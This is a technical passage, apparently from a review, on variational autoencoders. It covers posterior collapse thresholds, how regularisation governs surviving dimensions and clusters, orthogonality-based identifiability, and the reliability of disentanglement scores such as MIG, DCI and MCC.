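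The loss is therefore the same for every rotation, whatever the value of λ. The Gaussian and inverse multiquadratic kernels both meet the condition. An ordinary network can carry out the rotation exactly by absorbing R into the last layer of the encoder and Rᵀ into the first layer of the decoder.

The objective therefore gives the individual axes of such a model no meaning, and no reason to expect one of them to track a property such as size. One dimension of a trained WAE may still do so, because the initial weights can favour some axes by chance, and because an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, is not fully rotation-invariant.

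If the codes match the prior exactly, the objective leaves even more freedom. Each two-dimensional code can be rotated about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The codes remain normally distributed, and a decoder that undoes this twist gives the same reconstructions, but codes that were close together can end up far apart. The objective alone therefore does not fix the distances between codes either, though extreme twists may be hard for a network to learn.

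When the encoder is random and its posterior is diagonal, the reconstruction term depends on how the noise lines up with the decoder. InfoVAE with α = 0 keeps the full KL term, which prevents the noise from vanishing, so it should also keep the VAE's tendency towards perpendicular decoder columns. With α = 1, the posteriors can shrink towards points, and this tendency should fade as they do.

### Orthogonality instead of independence

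If diagonal posteriors work by making the decoder's columns perpendicular, that property may matter more than the factorised prior, as Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They point to normalising flows, which are invertible networks that compute the exact likelihood of the data. A flow with a standard normal prior has the same pressure towards low total correlation as a VAE, but standard flows do not disentangle.

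Their proposal is to define factors by their effects. Two factors are distinct if they change the observation in perpendicular directions, even if they are statistically dependent, as hair length and gender are. They prove that such factors are identifiable, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each (which may be nonlinear), under these assumptions:

- The map from factors to data is invertible and very smooth (real-analytic).
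- At every point, the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular.
- Varying several factors jointly reveals nothing about how these directions turn that varying them one at a time would not. This condition applies to any two models under comparison.
- Either the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, or they may be dependent but have bounded ranges in which every combination of values is possible.

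The independent case also requires the map to meet certain conditions as each factor approaches the end of its range. For example, the observation must remain bounded, which it does not when a linear map acts on Gaussian factors.

Requiring that all combinations of values be possible fixes the direction of the axes, as independence does in ICA. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have perpendicular effects, so orthogonality does not distinguish between them. But the largest distances from the centre occur only in the directions of the corners, so polar coordinates do not allow every combination of distance and angle. Cartesian coordinates allow every combination, so only they meet the requirement.

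The result from Simon and colleagues is best read as an example of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, an explicit bias in the model and a matching assumption about the data. Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the impossibility theorem covers arbitrary generative processes, and their result excludes most of them. For instance, if one factor changes the data twice as strongly as the other, rotating the latent space by 45 degrees destroys the perpendicularity that the result requires, which rules out the rotated alternative.

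Even when factors are identifiable in this sense, a VAE may not find them. In the evenly filled square of Rolínek and colleagues, the two factors have perpendicular effects and can take every combination of values. The square's sides are therefore identifiable in principle, since along rotated axes some combinations would be missing. The linear β-VAE still returned arbitrary rotations, because its objective depends only on the means and covariances of the data, which stay the same when the square is rotated.

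Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. All of them fitted the data about equally well. The unconstrained flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with a penalty on non-perpendicular columns often recovered them almost perfectly, whether the factors were dependent or independent. The data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the theory but don't show that natural data satisfy those assumptions.

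They also removed the bias from a β-VAE by replacing its diagonal posterior with a flexible one built from a flow. Rolínek and colleagues had done much the same with a full covariance matrix. In both cases disentanglement fell:

| Experiment | Dataset | Diagonal posterior | Unrestricted or flexible posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | synthetic, linear | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.31 |
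| Rolínek and colleagues | synthetic, nonlinear | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| Rolínek and colleagues | dSprites | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Simon and colleagues | Shapes3D | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The two teams used different scores, both between 0 and 1, so scores can only be compared within a row. The difference goes the same way in every row, which is fairly good evidence that the diagonal posterior matters. It is weaker evidence that orthogonality is the whole explanation, since a flow posterior may also change how much information the code carries and which dimensions collapse. The diagonal posterior is clearly not enough for reliable results, since on Shapes3D the standard deviation across ten seeds was almost as large as the mean.

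Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor rather than a property to verify in a given dataset. This makes the theorem cleaner but limits what a scientist can learn from it. The brightness of a lamp and the lightness of an object are separate properties, but increasing either one brightens the same pixels, so their effects are far from perpendicular. A model with perpendicular columns would have to represent them by some other pair of quantities.

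Another way to remove the free rotation is to drop the isotropic prior. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) proves identifiability for piecewise linear decoders whose prior is a mixture of normal distributions, without requiring labels or independent latent dimensions. The main requirement on the prior is that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. A single normal distribution fails because every rotation about its centre (after rescaling, if its variances differ) leaves it unchanged, but an asymmetric arrangement of several clusters can pass. The general theorem still recovers the latent space only up to a shift and a single linear map, which can include a rotation. To identify the individual axes, Wu also has to assume that the latent dimensions are uncorrelated within each mixture component, so their covariance matrices must again be diagonal.

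## How the regularisation weight decides which dimensions and clusters survive

The form of the posterior influences which way the latent axes point, but for a given dataset, the number of axes that carry any information depends mainly on the regularisation weight β and the decoder's noise variance σ². These two values also determine whether two groups in the data appear as two clusters or as one.

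### The collapse threshold in a linear VAE

Take a linear VAE with fixed σ² and consider one principal component, along which the data have variance v. Suppose that one latent dimension encodes it. For a data value x, the encoder returns the mean code ex and the posterior variance s², and the decoder returns wz. Multiplied by 2σ², the β-VAE loss for this component is

(1 − we)²v + w²s² + βσ²(e²v + s² − 1 − ln s²)

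The first term is the error when decoding the mean code, the second is the error that noise in the code adds, and the rest is the KL term. For a given w, the best encoder has s² = βσ²/(w² + βσ²) and e = w/(w² + βσ²). Substituting these leaves

βσ²·[v/u + ln(u/(βσ²))], where u = w² + βσ²

This expression is smallest at u = v, but u cannot be less than βσ² because w² cannot be negative. If v > βσ², the best decoder therefore has w² = v − βσ² and the dimension is active. If v ≤ βσ², the best w is zero and the dimension collapses.

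An active dimension reproduces only a fraction 1 − βσ²/v of each deviation from the mean, and it carries ½ ln(v/(βσ²)) nats. For data with variances 10, 4, 1.5 and 0.5 along four components, and σ² = 1, the fractions and the information are:

| Variance | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 (1.15 nats) | 0.80 (0.80 nats) | 0.50 (0.35 nats) |
| 4 | 0.75 (0.69 nats) | 0.50 (0.35 nats) | collapsed |
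| 1.5 | 0.33 (0.20 nats) | collapsed | collapsed |
| 0.5 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

The data are the same in every column, but the model has three active dimensions at β = 1, two at β = 2, one at β = 5 and none at β = 10. Since only the product βσ² matters, reducing σ² to 0.1 would keep all four components active at β = 1.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove this threshold for a broader class of linear models, including ones that predict a separate target. The threshold does not depend on the variance of the prior. They also tested it on nonlinear networks with five latent dimensions and σ² = 1, trained on MNIST. The five largest variances in those images are 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57, and the latent code collapsed completely when β reached about 5.

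Some collapse can be useful. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) considers data with a signal of variance ρ and noise of variance η in every direction. With σ² = 1, it places the collapse threshold at β = ρ + η and the best β at η. This β is best because the formula for w² then gives w² = ρ, so the decoder recovers the strength of the signal exactly, while directions that contain only noise are at the point of collapse. Scientists need to know η to use this result, and they often don't.

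A dimension just above the threshold is also slow to appear in training. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) gives the rate at which a linear model leaves the collapsed state, and this rate falls to zero at the threshold. For a component with variance 10 and σ² = 1, the rate at β = 9 is about a fiftieth of the rate at β = 1. A run that stops early may therefore lack a dimension that longer training would have activated.

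In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for total collapse in deep networks, with β fixed at 1: σ² must exceed the largest variance along any principal component. They trained nonlinear networks on normally distributed data whose largest variance was 1, and the KL term reached zero at σ² = 1. Their analysis shows when the collapsed state is stable against small changes, but a nonlinear model may have a better solution further away, as with the rare clusters discussed below. Their claim that the criterion is independent of architecture is therefore too strong.

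### Why a learned noise covariance lowers the threshold to β = 1

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) prove in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* that, in their linear model of normally distributed data, every latent dimension collapses for any β above 1. In the example above, one dimension survived at β = 5. The results are compatible because their decoder, unlike the one in the example, learns a full covariance matrix for its noise.

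Such a decoder can fit normally distributed data without using the code, by setting its noise covariance equal to the covariance of the data. This gives the highest possible log-likelihood with a KL term of zero. The β-VAE objective equals the ELBO minus (β − 1) times the KL term, and the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. For β > 1, any information in the code therefore makes the objective worse.

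Vu and colleagues reach the same conclusion differently. They take the equations that hold at any optimum and apply them repeatedly as updates. Each round multiplies the encoder's weights by 1/β, apart from a factor that stays bounded over any number of rounds, so the weights shrink to zero.

The multiplier is 1/β only because the learned noise covariance cancels out of the equations. If σ² is fixed, it stays in, and the multiplier for one principal component becomes r/(βσ²), where r is the variance that remains once the code is known. Near collapse, the code carries almost no information, so r is close to the component's total variance v, and the encoder's weight grows whenever v > βσ². Growth stops when r falls to βσ². The proof's method therefore gives the earlier threshold when the noise is fixed, and the limit of β = 1 does not apply.

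Many programs learn a single noise variance for all data dimensions, which is an intermediate case. Wang and Ziyin's formulas show that total collapse then occurs when β reaches the largest variance divided by the average variance. For the four variances above, the last dimension collapses at these weights:

| Decoder noise | β at which the last dimension collapses |
|---|---|
| fixed at σ² = 1 | 10 |
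| one learned variance | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| learned full covariance | 1 |

When the model learns a single noise variance σ², each dimension that collapses leaves more of the data's variation to be modelled as noise. This raises σ² and therefore the threshold βσ², which can make further dimensions collapse. At β = 2, the learned σ² is 3 and the threshold is 6, so only one dimension remains active, compared with two when σ² is fixed at 1. Wang and Ziyin show that learning σ², which Lucas and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for collapse, does not reliably prevent it.

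### The λβ-VAE

To prevent collapse, Vu and colleagues add a second reconstruction penalty, λ‖x − x̂‖², to the β-VAE loss. In their linear model, the multiplier near collapse becomes (1 + 2λv)/β, so a component survives if

v > (β − 1)/(2λ)

The penalty changes the threshold but does not remove it. With β = 5 and λ = 1, for example, the threshold is 2, and the components with variances 10 and 4 survive.

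If the decoder has fixed Gaussian noise, adding the penalty is equivalent to lowering β. The loss then contains the squared error twice, with weights 1/(2σ²) and λ, and dividing the whole loss by 1 + 2λσ² gives an ordinary β-VAE with weight β/(1 + 2λσ²).

Vu and colleagues first checked their theorem on simulated data with 100 measurements, five factors and ten latent dimensions, using 50 random starts per setting. The code collapsed for β > 1, whether they iterated the equations or trained with a standard optimiser. They then trained convolutional networks with 15 latent dimensions on dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographic version of MPI3D, with β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. They trained each model as a β-VAE for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 steps with λ between 0 and 32.

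On images, two disentanglement scores, MIG and SAP, peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined gradually, most strongly on MPI3D, with no abrupt collapse above β = 1. This is consistent with the theorem not applying to these models. Their Bernoulli decoder treats pixels as independent given the code, so it cannot reproduce the structure of an image without using the code.

A positive λ improved both the reconstructions and the scores at large β. But a lower β would also have improved the reconstructions, so comparing models at the same β cannot show whether adding λ does more than lowering β would. With a Bernoulli decoder, the two changes are similar but not identical. A more informative comparison would match each λβ-VAE with a β-VAE that has the same reconstruction error. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping information in the code does not by itself align the latent dimensions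 with the true factors.

### When two clusters merge

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, finds a similar threshold for clusters. He studies an idealised VAE for data in a few classes, where all members of a class are identical. Each class has one normal posterior. At each point in latent space, the decoder returns the average of the class images, weighted by the probability that a code at that point came from each class. Where two posteriors overlap, the decoder therefore blends their images, which causes reconstruction error. Moving the posteriors apart reduces this error but raises the KL term.

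For two classes with images a₁ and a₂, Kalinin defines the coupling

R = ‖a₁ − a₂‖²/(8βσ²)

which measures the error from confusing the classes relative to the KL term. If two equally common classes lie at a and −a, this is a²/(2βσ²). They separate only if R > ½, or in other words if a² > βσ². This is the linear threshold again, because data that take the values a and −a equally often have variance a².

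Above the threshold, the posteriors have means m and −m and variance s², with m² + s² = 1. Between them the decoder's output follows a·tanh(z/ℓ), changing from one class to the other over a zone that Kalinin calls a wall. Its width is ℓ = s²/m. If a² = 20 and σ² = 1, his formulas give approximately:

| β | R | Distance between centres | Posterior standard deviation | Wall width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
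| 0.1 | 100 | 1.92 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | no wall |

The centres can never be more than 2 apart, however different the classes are, because m² + s² = 1. The distance in posterior standard deviations grows with R, but only from about 5.3 at R = 10 to 7.0 at R = 100. So once two clusters are clearly separate, the distance between them is a poor measure of how much the classes differ.

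A cluster's position along a latent axis is not straightforward to interpret either. Two clusters may line up along one latent dimension because the encoder uses diagonal posteriors, which give a wall at 45 degrees to the axes a higher loss than one perpendicular to an axis, by 0.28 at R = 10. Kalinin also compared layouts for three classes that share a continuous factor. Placing the classes one after another along the factor's own axis entangled class and factor more than giving them separate axes, but it had a lower loss.

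### Rare classes

A rare class takes up a smaller share of the latent space than of the data. The average code has to be zero, so the rare class lies far from the centre, and its posterior is narrower than that of the common class. It can appear as a small, isolated cluster at the edge of the map. At R = 1,000, a class that makes up 5% of the data receives only 0.2% of the prior's probability, so it appears about 25 times less often in samples from the prior than in the data.

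Whether such an island forms can depend on where training starts. When two classes differ in frequency, separating them becomes the better solution before the merged state becomes unstable. Converting Kalinin's results into distances between the class images, in units of √(βσ²), gives:

| Frequency of the rarer class | Separation becomes better at | Merged state becomes unstable at |
|---|---|---|
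| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 3% | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 10.1 |

When a 1% class lies at a distance of 10 from the common class and σ² = 1, separating them gives the lower loss for any β below about 6.7, but the merged state is locally stable for any β above 0.99. Between these values, a run that starts near the merged state can stay there, while another run with the same configuration keeps the classes apart. The criterion of Li and colleagues also fails in this range. The variance along the line between the classes is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99, so the criterion predicts total collapse whenever βσ² exceeds 0.99, even though separating the classes gives a lower loss until β reaches about 6.7.

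These limits also depend on how the data vary and how many dimensions the code has. If the common classes also vary along a continuous factor, the merged state of a 3% class becomes unstable at a distance between 3.2 and 3.7 instead of 5.9. In another of Kalinin's calculations, rare classes that stayed merged in a one-dimensional code separated when he allowed a second dimension. He did not measure how often trained networks get stuck in the merged state.

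A rare class has more possible outcomes when it resembles a blend of two common ones. Kalinin used a circle and a square as the common shapes and a rounded square as the rare one. Depending on its frequency and on R, the rounded square formed an island, disappeared into the wall between the common shapes, or formed its own layer between them. At one coupling and a frequency of 0.1%, the outcome also depended on the reconstruction error. The rounded square formed an island when the error compared individual pixels, but disappeared into the wall when the error compared blurred images.

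### A check on trained networks

The model predicts that raising β moves clusters together and widens the wall between them. Kalinin tested this on small images of handwritten zeros and ones, with two latent dimensions, four values of β from 2 to 16 and three seeds. The cluster centres moved together as predicted, but the measured wall became narrower.

Kalinin attributes much of the discrepancy to how the wall width was measured. He estimated it by fitting normal distributions to the mean codes, which leave out the posterior variance. Near collapse, the mean codes contract into a small region while the posteriors stay broad, so the fitted wall looks narrow even though the posteriors overlap heavily. The digits also vary within each class, and training may not have reached the optimum. He therefore does not count the experiment as quantitative confirmation of the wall-width formula.

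The same problem affects a scatter plot of mean codes. In the example with a² = 20, the mean codes at β = 18 form two separate points about 0.7 apart. If the plotting software scales the axes to fit the data, the gap looks as clean as it does at β = 1. But each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.94, so it is often impossible to tell a sampled code's class from its position. A plot of sampled codes would show one broad cloud.

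### What a single value of β can show

At fixed σ², the number of active dimensions is roughly the number of directions in which the data's variance exceeds βσ². This can differ from the number of factors, because a factor that changes only a few pixels may fall below the threshold, and a single factor such as rotation may take up two dimensions, as it did for Higgins and colleagues on dSprites. The count also depends on the cutoff for calling a dimension active, since a component whose variance is 2% above the threshold carries only 0.01 nats.

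In one idealised case, the number of dimensions used has a meaning that is independent of β and σ². *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) considers an ordinary VAE with a learned σ², trained on data that lie exactly on an r-dimensional surface. The best σ² then approaches zero, and the optimal code uses r precise dimensions and leaves the others at the prior. Real measurements usually do not lie exactly on such a surface because they contain noise in every direction. Dai and Wipf note that in practice people usually fix σ² near 1.

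Counting dimensions one at a time works only if the encoder learns a separate posterior variance for each. If the posterior variance is fixed and equal in all dimensions, the model can rotate its code freely. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) shows that the number of collapsed dimensions is then arbitrary within limits, because the same few directions of variation may be spread over a few or all of the latent dimensions. In a linear model, the rank of the covariance matrix of the mean codes still gives the number of independent directions.

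Training at several values of β is more informative than counting the surviving dimensions at one value. In the linear model with fixed noise variance σ², a dimension collapses when β reaches the variance of the component it encodes divided by σ². A dimension that survives a tenfold increase in β therefore reflects much stronger variation than one that disappears after a small increase.

The lack of a gap between clusters is weak evidence that the data form a single group, because the groups may be too similar to separate at the chosen βσ², or the run may have stayed in the merged state. A gap that remains in the sampled codes, and across seeds and a range of β, is better evidence of distinct groups. However, Kalinin's model can't be used to show that such a gap proves they exist, because the model assumes discrete classes. In his own calculations, discrete structure can also come from a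 continuous factor. When a code has too few dimensions, the best solution can divide such a factor into a few discrete levels, so that the decoded images jump at certain points along an axis. Trained networks rarely found this solution, and mostly dropped the extra factor or mixed it with the others.

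## How disentanglement is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Researchers use disentanglement scores to measure whether a trained model's codes match the known factors of variation behind each image, which counting its active dimensions or clusters does not show. All the scores need labels, so people mostly compute them on benchmark datasets such as dSprites. The scores measure different properties, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

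### Scores that hold a factor constant

The BetaVAE score, from Higgins and colleagues, tests whether a simple classifier can identify which factor is constant across a set of images. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, the software picks a factor, such as size, and a value for it. It draws 64 pairs of images that all share this value but otherwise vary at random, and averages the absolute difference between the latent codes of the two images in each pair. If one latent dimension encodes size, the average difference in that dimension is close to zero. A linear classifier predicts the constant factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

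Kim and Mnih noticed that the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even when the code disentangles all but one of the factors, because it can identify the last by elimination. Their FactorVAE score uses only the dimension that varies least within a batch, relative to its variance over the whole dataset. A majority vote assigns each dimension to a factor, and the score is again the accuracy.

### Scores that summarise a table

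The other scores start from a table that records, for each pair of a latent dimension and a factor, how much information the dimension gives about the factor.

- Mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues: for each factor, the difference between the two dimensions that carry the most information about it.
- Separated attribute predictability (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues: the same kind of gap, but in how well a linear model predicts the factor from one dimension alone.
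- Modularity, from Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer: for each dimension, 1 minus the average squared mutual information with the weaker factors, relative to the square for the strongest factor. It is 1 if the dimension carries information about one factor only.
- DCI, from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams: separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A model, often an ensemble of decision trees, predicts each factor from the whole code, and the table records how important each dimension is for the prediction. Disentanglement is high if each dimension matters for one factor only, and completeness is high if each factor depends on one dimension only. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.
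- InfoMEC, which Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*: separate scores for modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). InfoM divides each dimension's largest mutual information with any factor by its total over all factors. InfoC does the same for each factor across the dimensions. InfoE is how well a linear model predicts the factors from the whole code.
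- Mean correlation coefficient (MCC), common in research on independent component analysis: pair each factor with a different dimension so that the absolute correlations are as large as possible, and average them.

For K factors, the MIG formula is

MIG = (1/K)·Σₖ (I₁ₖ − I₂ₖ)/H(vₖ)

where I₁ₖ and I₂ₖ are the highest and second-highest mutual information between factor vₖ and any latent dimension. H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, the most information about it that a code can contain.

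Suppose a factor has four equally common values, so its entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. If one dimension identifies the value exactly and no other dimension carries information about it, the factor's contribution is (1.39 − 0)/1.39 = 1. If instead one dimension shows whether the value is in the lower or upper pair and another shows which member of the pair it is, each carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the contribution is (0.69 − 0.69)/1.39 = 0.

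The second code still identifies the value exactly. It also still satisfies the definition of disentanglement, because each dimension responds to one factor only. What it lacks is compactness (which DCI calls completeness), the property that each factor occupies only one dimension. DCI keeps the two properties apart. Its disentanglement score for latent dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 + (Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ)/ln K

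where pᵢₖ is the share of the dimension's importance that belongs to factor k. The overall score is an average in which each dimension counts in proportion to its total importance. For two independent factors a and b with four values each, and an ideal predictor, the scores are:

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for a, one for b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
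| Two dimensions share a, two others share b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One dimension identifies both a and b, another is unused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two dimensions, a + b and a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third code has a perfect MIG even though its only active dimension mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore class MIG and SAP as measures of compactness, and the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, modularity and DCI disentanglement as measures of disentanglement. The gains Vu and colleagues reported for the λβ-VAE were in MIG and SAP, so they are strictly gains in compactness.

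### Similar models, opposite rankings

Locatello and colleagues give an example from Shapes3D, where a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I had traversals that looked about equally disentangled:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE's MIG score is twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I's, but the DIP-VAE-I scores higher on DCI. The traversals match the DCI ranking slightly better, because one dimension of the FactorVAE also changes the object's shape a little. The DIP-VAE-I's penalty may explain its low MIG, since the penalty can spread one factor over several dimensions. This lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

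Over many models, the two scores agree better than this example suggests, and on dSprites they were the most strongly correlated pair. But some of this agreement may depend on the kinds of code that VAEs learn. Locatello and colleagues found that their models tended to have either one dimension per factor or several factors mixed over several dimensions. These patterns appear in the first and last rows of the table of codes, where MIG and DCI disentanglement coincide. When they applied both summaries to the same table of dimensions and factors, MIG agreed closely with SAP and DCI completeness, and less with DCI disentanglement.

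The method used to fill in the table also affects the results. For one well-disentangled Shapes3D model, the most entangled pair was object colour and size according to tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour according to mutual information. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, by an amount that depended on the dataset. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI summary, ideally computed from both tree importances and mutual information.

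### Settings inside a score

The BetaVAE score depends on the number of pairs in each average, which Chen and colleagues call L. They scored 20 ordinary VAEs at different values of L. A larger L raised the classifier's accuracy, narrowed the differences between models, and changed their ranking. Published BetaVAE scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same L.

Chen and colleagues also trained 200 β-VAEs and looked for the model on which the BetaVAE score and MIG disagreed most. This model ranked above 75% of the others by the BetaVAE score but above only 26% by MIG. Only size had a clean dimension of its own. The position factors were mixed, and two dimensions encoded rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions. They count both as faults that the BetaVAE score did not detect, but only the mixing of positions is a failure of disentanglement, while the duplicate rotation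 dimension is a failure of compactness.

MIG has its own limits on data with symmetrical objects. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so 40 evenly spaced angles give only 10 distinguishable orientations. For squares, a code can carry at most ln 10 of the ln 40 nats in the rotation factor, or 62%. A MIG well below 1 on dSprites may therefore partly reflect the dataset.

Computing mutual information from continuous codes usually means dividing each dimension into bins. Hsu and colleagues found that the choice of bins changed InfoM and InfoC drastically. They instead use a nearest-neighbour estimator, whose results barely depended on the number of neighbours. DCI is similarly sensitive to the maximum depth of its decision trees. Hsu and colleagues warn that it is easy to overestimate disentanglement and completeness without tuning that depth for prediction accuracy.

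Their own results show how much this can affect a comparison of loss variants. InfoM and DCI disentanglement are meant to measure the same property, and over all the methods they tested, the two had a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet they put β-VAE and β-TCVAE in opposite orders on three of four datasets:

| Dataset | InfoM, β-VAE | InfoM, β-TCVAE | DCI, β-VAE | DCI, β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
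| MPI3D | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Falcor3D (a scene under varying light and camera position) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Isaac3D (a simulated robot arm) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Some of these differences are small, so the disagreement is partly noise. But a paper that reported only one of the two scores could easily have named a different winner.

The reliability of the scores also depends on the number of labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues computed their scores twice and found that rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 examples but much less stable with 100.

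### Mean codes and sampled codes

The penalties in β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE-II act on sampled codes, but people usually use the mean code as the representation. Locatello and colleagues computed both kinds of code for 10,000 images, fitted a normal distribution to each set and calculated its total correlation. In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a larger β lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended, but substantially raised that of the mean codes. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the mean codes directly, kept their total correlation low. DIP-VAE-II also appeared to keep it low on some datasets, such as Shapes3D, but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

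The difference comes from the posterior noise, which adds to the variance of each sampled dimension but not to the covariance between dimensions. Any correlation between dimensions is therefore weaker in the sampled codes than in the mean codes.

Suppose an active dimension has a mean code with variance 0.99 and a posterior with variance 0.01. A second, almost collapsed dimension has a posterior variance of 1 and a mean code equal to 0.01 times the first dimension's mean code. The two mean codes are perfectly correlated, but the sampled codes have a covariance of 0.0099 and variances of about 1. The correlation between the sampled codes is therefore only about 0.01, so a penalty on them has almost nothing to correct.

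Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, found this pattern in the trained models that Locatello and colleagues had released. They distinguished active dimensions from passive ones, which have collapsed for every input, and from mixed ones, which are active for only some inputs. Active dimensions were equally disentangled in the mean and sampled codes. Passive dimensions were highly correlated with other dimensions in the mean codes but uncorrelated with them in the sampled codes. Because a larger β makes more dimensions collapse, these correlations also explain why the total correlation of the mean codes rises with β. Bonheme and Grzes conclude that mean codes are still suitable for later analysis, though removing the passive dimensions first may help.

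Their argument depends on active dimensions having very little posterior noise, which is no longer true near the collapse threshold. Suppose two active dimensions have mean codes with variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6. If their posteriors also have variance 0.5, the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.3. Dropping the passive dimensions would not remove this difference.

A score can also depend heavily on whether it is computed from mean or sampled codes. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for sampled codes, while Locatello and colleagues compute it from mean codes in 20 bins. If the bins span each dimension's own range, binning removes the difference in scale, so the faint copy in the example above appears exactly as informative as the original. A factor that the first dimension identifies perfectly would then contribute 0 to MIG instead of 1. With sampled codes, the copy would be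 almost pure noise, so the contribution would hardly change. The FactorVAE score and InfoMEC avoid much of this problem by leaving out inactive dimensions.

### Testing the scores on constructed codes

Trained models can't be used to check which score is right, because nobody knows independently how disentangled they are. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) therefore skipped training, drew factors at random and computed the codes from them with fixed formulas, so they knew the correct result in advance. Most of their tests used 1,000 samples and five factors. They focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², the share of the factors' variance that a model can predict from the whole code. Of the 62 papers they surveyed on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

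A disentanglement score should not change when the factors become more correlated but the formula that maps them to the code stays the same. MCC fails this test. When every dimension of the code was a linear mixture of the factors, MCC rose with the correlation between factors and reached 0.97.

One of their worked cases shows why. Let the first of three factors have its own latent dimension, and let the other two dimensions both equal v₂ + v₃. If v₂ and v₃ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with their sum, and

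MCC = (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2))/3

The MCC is 0.80 when the correlation ρ between v₂ and v₃ is 0, and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. In both cases, the code contains nothing about the difference between v₂ and v₃. The MCC is high at ρ = 0.9 because two strongly correlated factors each correlate strongly with their sum. The correlations used to calculate the MCC are accurate, but they do not show that the code separates the factors.

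DCI disentanglement was close to zero for even moderate mixing. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative, because a linear mixture can still contain all the information. But a low score is correct if the claim being tested is that each dimension responds to one factor, although it makes such a code hard to distinguish from a useless one. MIG had a clearer problem, because with five or more factors its score for perfectly disentangled codes fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. When factors are correlated, a dimension that encodes one of them also carries information about the others, so the gap that MIG measures shrinks. R² did not depend on the correlation, but it is equally high for separated and linearly mixed factors.

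**Lost factors.** In the next test, the code kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues report perfect DCI disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost, and they prove that the score tends to 1 with unlimited data. A factor that no dimension helps predict has zero importances, so it drops out of the weighted average.

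The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it also reports that DCI disentanglement falls steadily as factors disappear in the detailed experiment. One possible reason is that tree software often rescales the importances for each factor to sum to 1, so a factor missing from the code can still have nonzero importances that come from fitting noise. The proof assumes that this does not happen.

R² fell to about the fraction of factors that remained, and DCI informativeness would fall too. MIG also declines, because its average includes every factor. A large regularisation weight can remove whole factors from a VAE's code, so a model that has lost most of its factors could still look well disentangled if judged only by MCC or DCI disentanglement.

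A code can omit a redundant factor without losing information. When the omitted factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. But no score accounted for redundancy among three factors, such as when voltage equals current times resistance.

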